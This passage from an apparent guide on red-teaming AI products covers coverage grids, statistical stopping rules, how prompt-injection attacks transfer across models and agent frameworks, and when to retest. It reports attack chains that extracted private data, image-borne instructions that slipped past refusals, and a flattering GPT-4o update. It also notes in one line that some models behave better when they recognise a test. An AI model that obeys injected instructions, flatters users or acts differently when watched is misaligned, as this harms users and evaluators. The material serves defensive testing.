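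Good early results for a defence can be misleading. According to *AutoPI*, SecAlign's developers trained a model on two simple types of attack and reported that it resisted stronger ones it had not seen. Attackers later broke SecAlign's successor, Meta-SecAlign, by adapting their methods.

A red team's composition, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can also change what it finds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Two teams could therefore fill the same cell with tests of very different quality.

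An organisation could check its own coverage figures by recording each product's coverage at release and counting the failures that users and outside researchers report over the next year. It would need to compare products with similar risk, numbers of attempts and numbers of users. Otherwise, differences in reported failures might only reflect how popular the products are.

### How a full grid can miss a chain of weaknesses

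In the Microsoft operation described earlier, testers discovered internal functions, made the system write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private data. A grid might have a cell for each step and show all of them as attempted. A scanner testing the steps separately could rate the first as a minor leak and the other two as normal behaviour, since the product was supposed to write and run code. The serious harm appeared only when each step used the output of the one before.

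Adding every chain to the grid is impractical. The 400-cell grid described earlier allows about 64 million ordered chains of three different cells. Most would make no sense, but identifying the sensible ones requires understanding the product.

A grid may also leave out the part of the product where an attack chain succeeds. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that testers who ignore ordinary components, such as databases and input filters, will probably miss important vulnerabilities. Majumdar and colleagues criticise red teams for concentrating on flaws in models and overlooking failures that arise when models, users and their surroundings interact. A team could add rows for databases and user behaviour, but separate rows would still not show how these parts work together.

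### Using coverage to find gaps

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. Empty cells show what nobody has tried, but a cell can be filled by a poor attempt. Inozemtseva and Holmes likewise recommend using coverage to find poorly tested parts of a program, and advise against setting a target percentage.

*CART* (2026) applies this using a matrix of risk types against model capabilities. Testers use the matrix to find combinations with few or no tests, and to see whether failures are concentrated in one capability, such as tool use, or spread across several. If they are concentrated, fixing that capability might prevent many of them.

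The list of gaps is more useful to an expert team than the percentage. Suppose a scan reaches 380 of the 400 cells for an email agent, and all 20 empty cells involve messages the agent sends without approval. A manager who sees only the 95 per cent figure may move on to the next product, but an expert who sees the list would know to start with those messages.

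## When to stop testing one product

An expert who has worked through the gaps in an email agent's coverage must still decide when to move on to another product. If the team fixes a stopping rule before testing starts, the decision doesn't depend on how the expert feels that week. To choose a sensible rule, the team needs some idea of how much its testing has missed. Statisticians can estimate this from what testers found, but their methods rely on assumptions that often don't hold for attacks on AI products.

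### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next event will be of a kind not seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds of event seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher machine during the Second World War.

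Suppose testers have collected 200 conversations in which a product failed and sorted them by type of failure. If 12 types appear only once, the chance that the next failing conversation shows a new type is about 12/200, or 6 per cent. Testers should therefore expect to need about 17 more failing conversations to find one.

The estimate works because we can learn about rare types that have not appeared from those that have appeared once. If a type has probability *p* of appearing in any one failing conversation, it appears exactly once in *n* conversations with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types and dividing by *n* gives the average value of the estimate, Σ*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. The average chance that the next conversation has an unseen type is Σ*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Each term in the second sum is the matching term in the first multiplied by 1 − *p*, which is close to 1 for rare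 types.

The 6 per cent applies only to failing conversations. If the testers needed 20,000 conversations to collect 200 failures, the chance that the next conversation shows a new type of failure is 12/20,000, or 0.06 per cent. A product with 10,000 similar conversations a day would still produce about six such failures on the first day. The estimate also depends on how the testers sort failures. If they merge similar types, fewer types appear only once and the estimate falls, although the product is no safer. They should therefore decide on the categories before counting.

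Two hundred observations may be too few for a firm conclusion. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, for *N* independent observations, the error is at most 1/*N* + 2.42√[ln(80)/*N*] with 95 per cent confidence. For 200 observations, this limit is 36 percentage points. The guarantee holds for every possible mix of types, so the error is usually much smaller. However, the team would need about 10,300 failing conversations to guarantee an error of at most five points.

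Fuzzers produce far more data. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing like a survey of species in a rainforest, where each input is an animal and each path through the program is a species. Böhme tested this approach on libjpeg-turbo, an image-processing library that a fuzzer attacked for a week without causing a crash.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
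| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Expected wait for the next new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

The time since the last discovery varied by up to four orders of magnitude, often within a minute. An engineer who looked only at that time might have decided to stop at 12 hours and to continue at 24, when the estimates support continuing at 12 and stopping at 24. A red team that stops after one week without a finding relies on a similarly noisy signal.

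A related formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, estimates how many types remain unseen. It squares the number of types seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. After 24 hours the fuzzer had taken 95 paths exactly once and 42 exactly twice, so the formula gives 95²/(2 × 42), or about 107 unseen paths and 5,200 in total. The fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week. The estimate from the 12-hour figures was about 6,370, which now looks too high.

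*STADS* also forecast how much of the code the fuzzer would reach later, and was within one percentage point in eight of 11 cases. In one of the others, it predicted 71.7 per cent after 15 minutes and the fuzzer reached 83.3 per cent. The fuzzer learns from inputs that reach new code, so it can suddenly improve. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias, because the chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign.

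The Good-Turing estimate can also be too high. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) examines this problem in programs whose parts depend on one another. An input that enters a new chain of functions adds every function in the chain to the count of functions seen once. A red team would make the same mistake if it counted one unusual conversation under five types of failure.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the approach to deployed machine learning systems. It also counts situations that appear in the data too rarely to show how well the system handles them. Testers could likewise treat a type of attack as untested until they have tried it some minimum number of times.

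### Comparing two testers

Two testers who work separately on one product can estimate how many flaws they have both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose the first tester finds 12 flaws, the second finds ten, and six are the same. The second tester found half of the first tester's flaws. If the second tester was just as good at finding the other flaws, ten is half of the total, so the product has 20 flaws. The testers have found 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain. In general, the estimated total is the two counts multiplied together, divided by the number of flaws both testers found.

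This estimate is too low if both testers find the same easy flaws. *STAR* (2024) notes that red teamers may gravitate towards weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit, and that rewards for easily identified harms can make this worse. Suppose a product has ten easy flaws and 30 hard ones, and each tester finds 80 per cent of the easy flaws and 10 per cent of the hard ones. Each finds 11 on average, with about 6.7 in common, so the estimated total is 18. Together they have found about 15, so they would think that about three remain, when about 25 do.

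Keeping the testers apart doesn't solve this. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same problem with separately written versions of a program. Even if the teams never communicate, their versions tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others.

Testers with very different skills can cause the opposite error. A linguist and a security engineer might together find nearly every flaw but share almost no findings, which would make the estimate of total flaws far too high. Capture-recapture is most useful with two testers of similar background. If they share few findings, the team has good reason to continue, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that it can stop.

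### Why each further flaw costs more

Testers tend to find the easiest flaws first, so the rest are harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system, whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

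The example portfolio assumes that every class A flaw has the same finding rate, 0.25 per week, so 12 clean weeks reduce the chance of a serious flaw from 50 to 5 per cent. If half the flaws instead had a rate of 0.45 and the other half 0.05, the average rate would be the same, but the chance after 12 clean weeks would still be 22 per cent.

In fuzzing, the effort needed to find another bug can rise steeply. Böhme and Falk concluded that each further bug may require twice as many machines, based on over four years of processor time and nearly 300 open-source programs. They simulated the extra machines by speeding up the records of real runs, which leaves out the work of coordinating machines, so the real effort would be higher.

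In their hypothetical example, Google runs its fuzzers on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new, then uses 2.5 million machines and finds five critical bugs, which it fixes. By their rule, an attacker who ran the same fuzzers for a month on 250 million machines would find at most about five more. Thorough testing can therefore make it very expensive for attackers to find more bugs with the same method, though they may have a different one.

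Bug bounties, in which organisations pay outsiders who report flaws, give evidence about human testers. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne. Reports usually peaked within weeks of a programme's launch, then declined roughly in proportion to 1/*t*⁰·⁴, where *t* is time since launch, so a programme ten times as old receives about 60 per cent fewer reports per week. Twitter's programme was among the exceptions, and its rate stayed almost constant.

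The decline partly reflects researchers moving to newer programmes, as well as the difficulty of the remaining flaws. In one of the study's models, each new launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to each existing programme. Individual researchers have a financial reason to move. Within one programme, the chance of reaching a given number of bugs fell faster than the rewards rose, so the expected payoff at the tenth bug was about a third of that at the first. Across all programmes, the expected payoff rose slightly with each bug.

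Doubling the number of researchers in a programme was nevertheless associated with slightly more than twice as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person brings different skills and soon runs out of bugs that those skills can find, and they recommend recruiting newcomers over trying to keep those who have already done well. Well-known companies may attract both more researchers and more reports, and the data don't show how many hours anyone spent. Still, an expert team should be slow to stop testing a product when only one tester has run out of ideas.

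### Why these estimates can fail for AI products

The Good-Turing guarantee applies to independent random draws from a fixed set of possibilities. Attackers and expert testers choose each prompt based on the last answer, so the guarantee doesn't cover their conversations.

A new method can also reveal types of failure that the old one could never produce. Böhme says estimates from a fuzzer apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. In the Microsoft operation where a model refused typed requests but often complied when the instruction was in an image, a tester who sent only text might have seen every type of failure that text could produce several times. The Good-Turing estimate would then have been zero, even though an image could still have revealed a new type. A team can avoid this false confidence by keeping a separate count for each method and starting from zero when it adds one.

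Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave better than they would in real use.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses small tests to predict failures that would appear only once a model had many users. The method starts from a query's elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that the query produces a harmful answer. Testers can estimate *p* by sampling many answers, or calculate the chance of one particular harmful answer directly from the model's output probabilities.

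The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). If *S* is the share of queries that score above ψ, then among the highest scores ln *S* is often close to a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* and *b* are constants. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest-scoring queries and extend it. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, they use the line to find the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed, then convert that score back to a probability.

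They tested this with requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Forecasts that are too low are the most serious errors, because a team relying on them could stop testing too soon.

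Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, though it could word the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each one for a keyword. They correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether any query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

The forecasts can also help to divide a testing budget. Jones and colleagues used them to predict which of two attacking models would find a stronger attack with a fixed amount of computing. The better model used 10 to 100 times as much computing per query as the other. The forecasts were right in 63 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right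 79 per cent of the time.

These results apply only to queries of the same kind as those in the test, from people who don't adapt to the model's answers. The researchers acknowledge both limits. They did not test deployments of millions or billions of queries. The method suits a team that has already defined a harm and an attack and wants to know whether a clean result will hold for many more users. It can't forecast the effect of a newly invented attack.

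### When attack success rates are comparable

A team might plan to stop testing a product when its attack success rate falls below a limit or below last year's figure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) argues that such comparisons are often unsound because the rates measure different things.

In one comparison that researchers examined, an attack method scored 89 per cent and its rival 31 per cent. The first method had 392 tries at each harmful request and succeeded if any answer was harmful, while the rival was scored on a single answer. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The researchers also sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model up to 50 times each, on a setting that makes answers more random. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83 per cent of the requests.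 In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attack methods scored 88 per cent on that model, although the two studies used different judges.

A judge's errors can make equally safe products look different. Suppose the true attack success rate is 50 per cent on each of two products, and the judge labels 80 per cent of each product's answers correctly. On the first product it flags 90 per cent of harmful answers and 30 per cent of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60 per cent. On the second it flags 76 per cent of harmful answers and 16 per cent of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46 per cent.

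Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges frequently mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. A repair could cause similar errors if it makes a product refuse in a way the judge doesn't recognise.

The requests themselves may not be harmful. One set of supposedly forbidden requests included a question about how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied.

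A team that stops at a given success rate should keep the requests, the number of tries and the definition of success the same across tests. It should also have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each product, and again after each major repair. None of this is necessary if the team only wants examples of failure, because one real leak of a customer's data is a finding whatever the success rate.

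### Failure rates that no test can show

For some products, even a very low failure rate would be too high. Regulators may require aircraft software, for example, to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy running continuously would take, on average, about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years.

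Repairing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli projected that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing is practical only if a system runs rarely and each test is very quick. If the system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait would be 16 days. Each test of an AI agent usually takes much longer than a tenth of a second, and users may run the agent thousands of times a day.

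Littlewood and Strigini put the limit more simply. If testers start with no useful beliefs about a system's failure rate and see no failures in a period *t*₀, the chance of getting through a further period *t* without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). Applied to prompts instead of time, this gives a product with 3,000 clean test prompts an even chance of failing within the next 3,000, even if users' prompts resemble the tests. At 10,000 prompts a day, users would send that many in about seven hours. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate from the same evidence, but under either calculation, a few thousand prompts are too few to show a failure rate as low as one in a billion.

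Testers can claim more only if they have strong evidence besides the tests, such as a simple design or a small change to a system with a long record. Large language models are not simple, and a new base model is not a small change. A company that can't accept a single large fraudulent payment should therefore not rely on tests of its payment agent. It could enforce a payment limit with a small, conventional program outside the model, because engineers can check such a program much more thoroughly.

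### Three stopping rules for a class A product

In the example portfolio, a class A product has a 50 per cent chance of a serious flaw, which would cause a loss of 100 units. The simplest stopping rule is to test such a product for a fixed time, such as eight weeks.

Under a falling-yield rule, the expert stays on a product until another week there is worth less than a week elsewhere. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of a software fuzzer that stops when it reaches fewer than ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. After *t* clean weeks on the class A product, the chance that it has a flaw is 1/[1 + exp(0.25*t*)], and the expected weekly yield is 25 times that chance. Under the equal-value rule, time elsewhere in the portfolio is worth about 1.8 units per week, so the expert stops after 10.3 clean weeks. That is longer than in the plan fixed in January,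 because finding flaws early frees some time.

Under a third rule, the expert stops when an attack would no longer be worth its cost to the attacker. Suppose an attacker would gain 100 units from the flaw, finds it at the same rate as the expert, and knows how long the product has tested clean. The attacker's expected gain per week is then also 25 times the chance that the product has a flaw. If a week's work costs the attacker 5 units, attacking stops being worthwhile after 5.5 clean weeks. If it costs 1 unit, the expert must continue for 12.7 weeks.

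The table assumes that the expert leaves a product once they find the flaw, except under the fixed rule. The last column uses the same stopping times but assumes that half the flaws have a finding rate of 0.45 and the other half have a rate of 0.05.

| Stopping rule | Longest test, weeks | Average test, weeks | Expected loss left, equally hard flaws | Expected loss left, mixed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
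| Fixed time | 8 | 8 | 6.8 | 17.4 |
| Falling yield | 10.3 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 15.2 |
| Attacker's cost of 5 units a week | 5.5 | 4.3 | 12.5 | 21.0 |
| Attacker's cost of 1 unit a week | 12.7 | 8.3 | 2.1 | 13.3 |

Here, the falling-yield rule takes less time on average than the fixed rule and leaves less risk. But a fixed period is easier to plan and gives slow work time to produce findings. A team can combine the two by guaranteeing each class A product a few weeks of testing before applying the yield rule.

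The attacker's cost is the right measure when the main danger is a criminal looking for profit. However, it is difficult to estimate and can fall sharply when somebody publishes or automates an attack. It also does not apply to accidents, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, because they happen without an attacker.

A product can still be risky when testing finds few new flaws. If the team knew that some flaws were easy to find and others hard, the falling-yield rule would have it stop after 7.7 weeks instead of 10.3, leaving about 18 units of expected loss. Most of the remaining flaws would be hard to find, so another week from the same expert would achieve little.

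Switching to a different expert might reduce expected loss much more than continuing with the same one. Suppose the first expert has finished eight clean weeks, and the flaws that are hard for that person to find are easy for a colleague, and vice versa. Another week from the first expert would remove about 1.6 units of expected loss. The colleague's first week would remove about 9, or about 5 if the colleague spent half of it learning how the product works. Before closing a class A product, a team should therefore give a colleague with different skills a week to try to break it.

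## How far a finding in one product applies to others

Dozens of products may run on one base model, and they often also share a platform, the software that handles jobs such as filtering, memory and access to tools. A flaw in one product may therefore be evidence of flaws in others, a possibility the example portfolio leaves out. People disagree about whether experts should concentrate on the shared models and platforms or on finished products.

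The main argument for testing shared parts first is that one repair can protect everything built on them. Microsoft's image model MAI-Image-2, for example, runs inside Bing Image Creator, and customers can also build it into their own applications. Experts testing those applications separately might keep finding the same weakness in the model, which its developers could repair once. Microsoft has separate requirements for models and platforms, so some of this work happens before anyone builds a product. Its red team also put the Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair.

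Products can also share filters. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model, the company inspects the results of tool calls for hidden instructions in many of its products before the model acts on them. Improving this check would help all those products, but an attacker who learned to evade it could threaten them all.

The same fix may not suit every product. A model that refuses to describe violence may be right for a school tutor but useless to a crime novelist. An organisation that buys its base model from another company can't retrain it, and may have to add a filter while it waits for the supplier to fix the model.

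The case for testing finished products is that the worst flaws often lie outside the model. In one Microsoft operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an AI service for processing videos used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. An attacker could have reached internal resources by uploading a crafted file. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. Outside researchers also found a way to reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot from the lengths of the pieces in which they were sent. Retraining the model would not have fixed either flaw.

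Microsoft's 2026 report also argues that the risk from agents increasingly depends on how developers combine models, tools and permissions, and that evaluations of single models are less effective at revealing these risks. But products can share ordinary software too. After the FFmpeg finding, a team with a good inventory could look up every other product that used the old version, without attacking any of them.

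### Attacks that work on more than one model

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. The agents ran on 22 models, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers then tried attacks that had worked on one model against the others. The paper reports that models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses, and warns of correlated failures. In a talk about the results, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou put the share of attacks that worked on other models at 15 to 50 per cent.

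The organisers also looked for attacks that worked in different situations. They kept the wording of one attack almost fixed and changed only the harmful task it requested. It succeeded in 45 to 58 per cent of the situations tested on three Google models, and in 33 per cent on one model each from Cohere and Meta.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 272,000 attempted attacks from a newer competition, in which 464 people hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read. The attempts covered 13 models and 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on those models and two others, keeping the scenario, the earlier conversation and the attack text the same. Four models that could not read images received only 2,449 of these attacks.

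The success rate in these reruns ranged from 2.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53 per cent on Qwen3 VL 235B, and depended heavily on which model the attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. The attacks that had beaten Qwen never worked on Opus and worked 1 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but worked 25 to 64 per cent of the time on the more vulnerable models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a US government summary of the results, also notes this asymmetry.

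A team whose portfolio uses several base models should build its stored tests from attacks that beat the strongest model. It should also run each test more than once. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although those on the Claude and GPT models still succeeded at least half the time.

The rates may overstate how often a newly discovered attack would work elsewhere, because competitors could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. But some attacks clearly apply widely. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports that in another 2026 competition, with 21 scenarios, many of the 1,433 winning attacks had forms that worked across different types of application.

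### The same model in different products

These reruns changed the model and kept the situation fixed. A team with many products on one base model needs evidence from tests that keep the model fixed and change the situation. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) argues that an agent's safety depends on the model, the software that runs it and the setting where it works, so a result for the model alone may not hold for the agent.

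*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three agent frameworks, which are programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. The 120 test cases were set in simulated offices, with malicious material in a file of working instructions, an email or a web page. The table gives the percentage of attacks that fully achieved their harmful goal.

| Framework | Instruction file | Email | Web page | All |
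|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0 | 45.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Nanobot | 50.0 | 62.5 | 33.3 | 48.6 |
| NemoClaw | 58.3 | 58.3 | 20.8 | 45.8 |

Instruction files were the main danger in OpenClaw, but email was the main danger in Nanobot, so a team that had tested the model only in OpenClaw would have expected the wrong one. The two frameworks differed by 17.5 percentage points on email, which is seven of 40 cases, so chance may explain part of the gap. Changing the model made more difference. When Wei and colleagues ran five models in OpenClaw, the overall rate ranged from 40 to 75 per cent. This supports testing the base model first, although three frameworks are too few to show how much products can differ.

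Averages can also hide large changes in opposite directions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The models gave 60,112 scored answers, either directly or through one of three kinds of surrounding software. Two kinds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which split each question into smaller tasks, lowered it by 7.3 points. On the sycophancy questions, splitting lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

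Part of this effect came from the test itself, because splitting a question usually removed its multiple-choice options from the smaller tasks. Changing the answer format alone could move scores by 5 to 20 points. Gringras still concludes that each configuration needs its own test. The study didn't include attacks, but it gives a red team good reason not to assume that a small average change applies to its own product.

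Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. The chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts was 4.1 per cent when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3 per cent in coding and zero when it used other tools. The scenarios and attacks also differed between these settings, so the setting alone can't explain the gap. Nobody designed the attacks for Fable 5.1, and an attacker who targeted it directly might succeed more often.

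The test also shows why it can be hard to say which base model a product uses. Anthropic's safety filters sent about half of the coding runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The two models resisted the attacks about equally well, but a team can't assume that will always be true, so its inventory should list every model that may answer a product's users.

### What sharing does to a sample

Kaur's correction for clusters of similar prompts also applies to products. Suppose a team tests *n* products, *m* on each base model, and results for any two products on the same base model have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, one result doesn't help predict the other, and if *r* is 1, the two results are always the same.

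If the results from *n* products are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/*n*. If *m* products share each base model and their results have correlation *r*, each result has covariance *r*σ² with *m* − 1 others. The variance of the average is then σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]/*n*, the same as for *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*] independent products. With *r* = 0.5, thirty products split evenly across three base models count as 30/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 5.5, independent products.

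| Products tested | Base models | Independent products, *r* = 0.1 | Independent products, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 15.8 | 5.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 300 | 3 | 27.5 | 5.9 |

When *r* is 0.5, testing ten times as many products on the same three base models barely increases the effective sample size, but spreading 30 tests over ten base models instead of three nearly triples it. These figures are probably too high, because the formula treats base models as independent and the competitions found attacks that worked on many of them.

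The correction matters when a team selects a few base models and tests the products built on them, or wants to predict the safety of next year's products. If 30 clean products count as 5.5, the upper bound on the share with a flaw rises from about 10 to about 40 per cent. The correction doesn't affect the earlier bounds for random draws from class C.

The value of *r* depends on the kind of flaw. It is probably high for a tendency to obey hidden instructions, which comes largely from the model, and low for a permission that one product team set by mistake. A team should use its own records to estimate *r* separately for each kind of flaw.

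Correlation also makes each finding more useful. If every product has a chance *p* of a flaw, and the correlation between two products on the same base model is *r*, both are flawed with probability *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). Dividing by *p* gives the chance that the second is flawed when the first is, which is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). For class B chatbots with *p* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5, a flaw in one raises the chance of a flaw in the other from 30 to 65 per cent. If the first has no flaw, the chance falls to 15 per cent.

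### Testing shared parts once

An expert team can test the shared model and platform in depth once, retest them when either changes, and test in each product only what that product adds. Suppose the 40 class B chatbots share one base model and platform, half their expected loss comes from flaws in these shared parts, and each such flaw would affect every chatbot. Suppose also that an expert who searches only the shared parts, or only a chatbot's own parts, gets through them twice as fast as one who searches both. The best plan in the example portfolio gives class B about 42 expert-weeks.

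| Use of the 42 weeks | Expected loss removed, of 240 |
|---|---|
| Test each chatbot whole and repair each flaw only in the chatbot where the expert found it | 98 |
| Test each chatbot whole and repair shared flaws everywhere | 169 |
| Test the shared parts for four weeks, then only what each chatbot adds | 191 |

Most of the gain comes from repairing a shared flaw in every product that has it. An organisation can do this without changing its testing schedule if somebody checks whether the cause of each finding lies in a shared part. Avoiding repeated searches of the same parts adds less. If only a tenth of the expected loss came from shared parts, the three plans would remove about 98, 112 and 118 units, and dividing up the searches would hardly be worth the effort.

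Testing components separately can miss chains of weaknesses, but combining components can also make a product safer. Sinha and colleagues point out that developers can build a secure system from insecure components by putting the right controls around them. For example, a model that sometimes obeys hidden instructions may be acceptable in an email agent that can't send anything without the user's approval.

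Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a language model given untrusted material could produce any output, and could reveal any private information it has been given. An expert who takes this advice can leave the question of how often the base model gives in to the shared test, and spend the product test finding out what damage would follow. For an email agent, the parts to examine are:

- the tools, including which messages the agent can send, move or delete without approval, and to whom it can send them
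- the data, including mailboxes, attachments and contacts, and anything the agent remembers between conversations
- the users, and the outsiders who can put text in front of the agent by sending an email
- the product team's instructions to the model, and any shared safeguard the team has changed or switched off
- the ordinary software that opens attachments, handles logins and connects to the mail server.

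The expert should then attack the complete agent, which can both read private mail and send messages. A day of testing may be enough for an internal drafting aid that adds only a page of instructions to the same base model, because it doesn't combine those two abilities.

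## When to test a product again

An expert who spends a week attacking an email agent learns how the agent behaved that week. Those results become less reliable when the agent changes. The example portfolio assumes that no product changes during the year, but real products change often.

People disagree about what should prompt a new test. A fixed calendar is easy to plan and audit. Testing after changes puts effort where old results are most doubtful, if the experts hear about the changes. Continuous testing, in which software reruns stored attacks after every change, responds fastest but covers only those attacks. Microsoft says in *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), which announces two development tools, that AI safety must become "a continuous engineering discipline rather than a periodic checkpoint".

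### What makes a result unreliable

A re-test trigger is an event that makes an earlier result unreliable. The most obvious one is a new base model, which a supplier may introduce without warning. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the automated tests and user trials had looked good, and none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery.

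Changing a product's instructions can affect its behavior as much as changing its model. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI blamed a change that had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours, and said the underlying model was not the cause. A team that retested only after model upgrades would not have tested this change.

The 2026 experiments described earlier show how much such changes can shift results. In one agent framework, attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on the weakest model as on the strongest, and adding a filter to GPT-5.2 changed which attacks worked best.

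A new tool, permission or user group can make an old failure more harmful even if the model behaves as before. For example, a bad reply from an email assistant can do more harm once the assistant can send replies instead of only drafting them. A new attack method also makes earlier tests that found no problems less reliable, even if the product has not changed.

A team that expects such changes shouldn't use its whole budget in January. Suppose a class A product gets a new base model at mid-year, which restores its original 50 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and the year's expected loss is divided equally between the two halves. Eight weeks of testing in January would then remove about 22 units of expected loss, all before the upgrade. Four weeks in January and four just after the upgrade would remove about 32. If no upgrade came, splitting the testing would remove about 6 fewer units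 than doing it all in January, because some flaws would stay in the product for longer. Splitting is therefore better if the chance of an upgrade is above about 37 per cent.

### Calendars and triggers in existing rules

PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025), the card industry's security standard, requires companies that handle payment cards to run penetration tests at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change to infrastructure or applications. It also requires largely automated scans for known weaknesses that outsiders could reach, every three months and after significant changes. When a penetration test finds an exploitable weakness, the testers must repeat the test to confirm the repair.

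The difficulty is deciding which changes are significant. PCI SSC's *What is meant by "significant change" in PCI DSS?* lists six kinds of change that a company must at least evaluate, including new or upgraded hardware and software, changes in how card data moves or where the company stores it, and changes to suppliers or their services. The company then decides which are significant for its own systems. An AI team could do the same by giving product teams a short list of changes they must always report and letting the experts decide which need a test. The list should include a new version of a supplier's model.

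A single clean test is not enough reason to lengthen the interval between tests. It makes a flaw less likely, but it may also mean that the tester missed one. PCI SSC goes too far in advising that a penetration test that finds nothing typically reflects badly on the tester.

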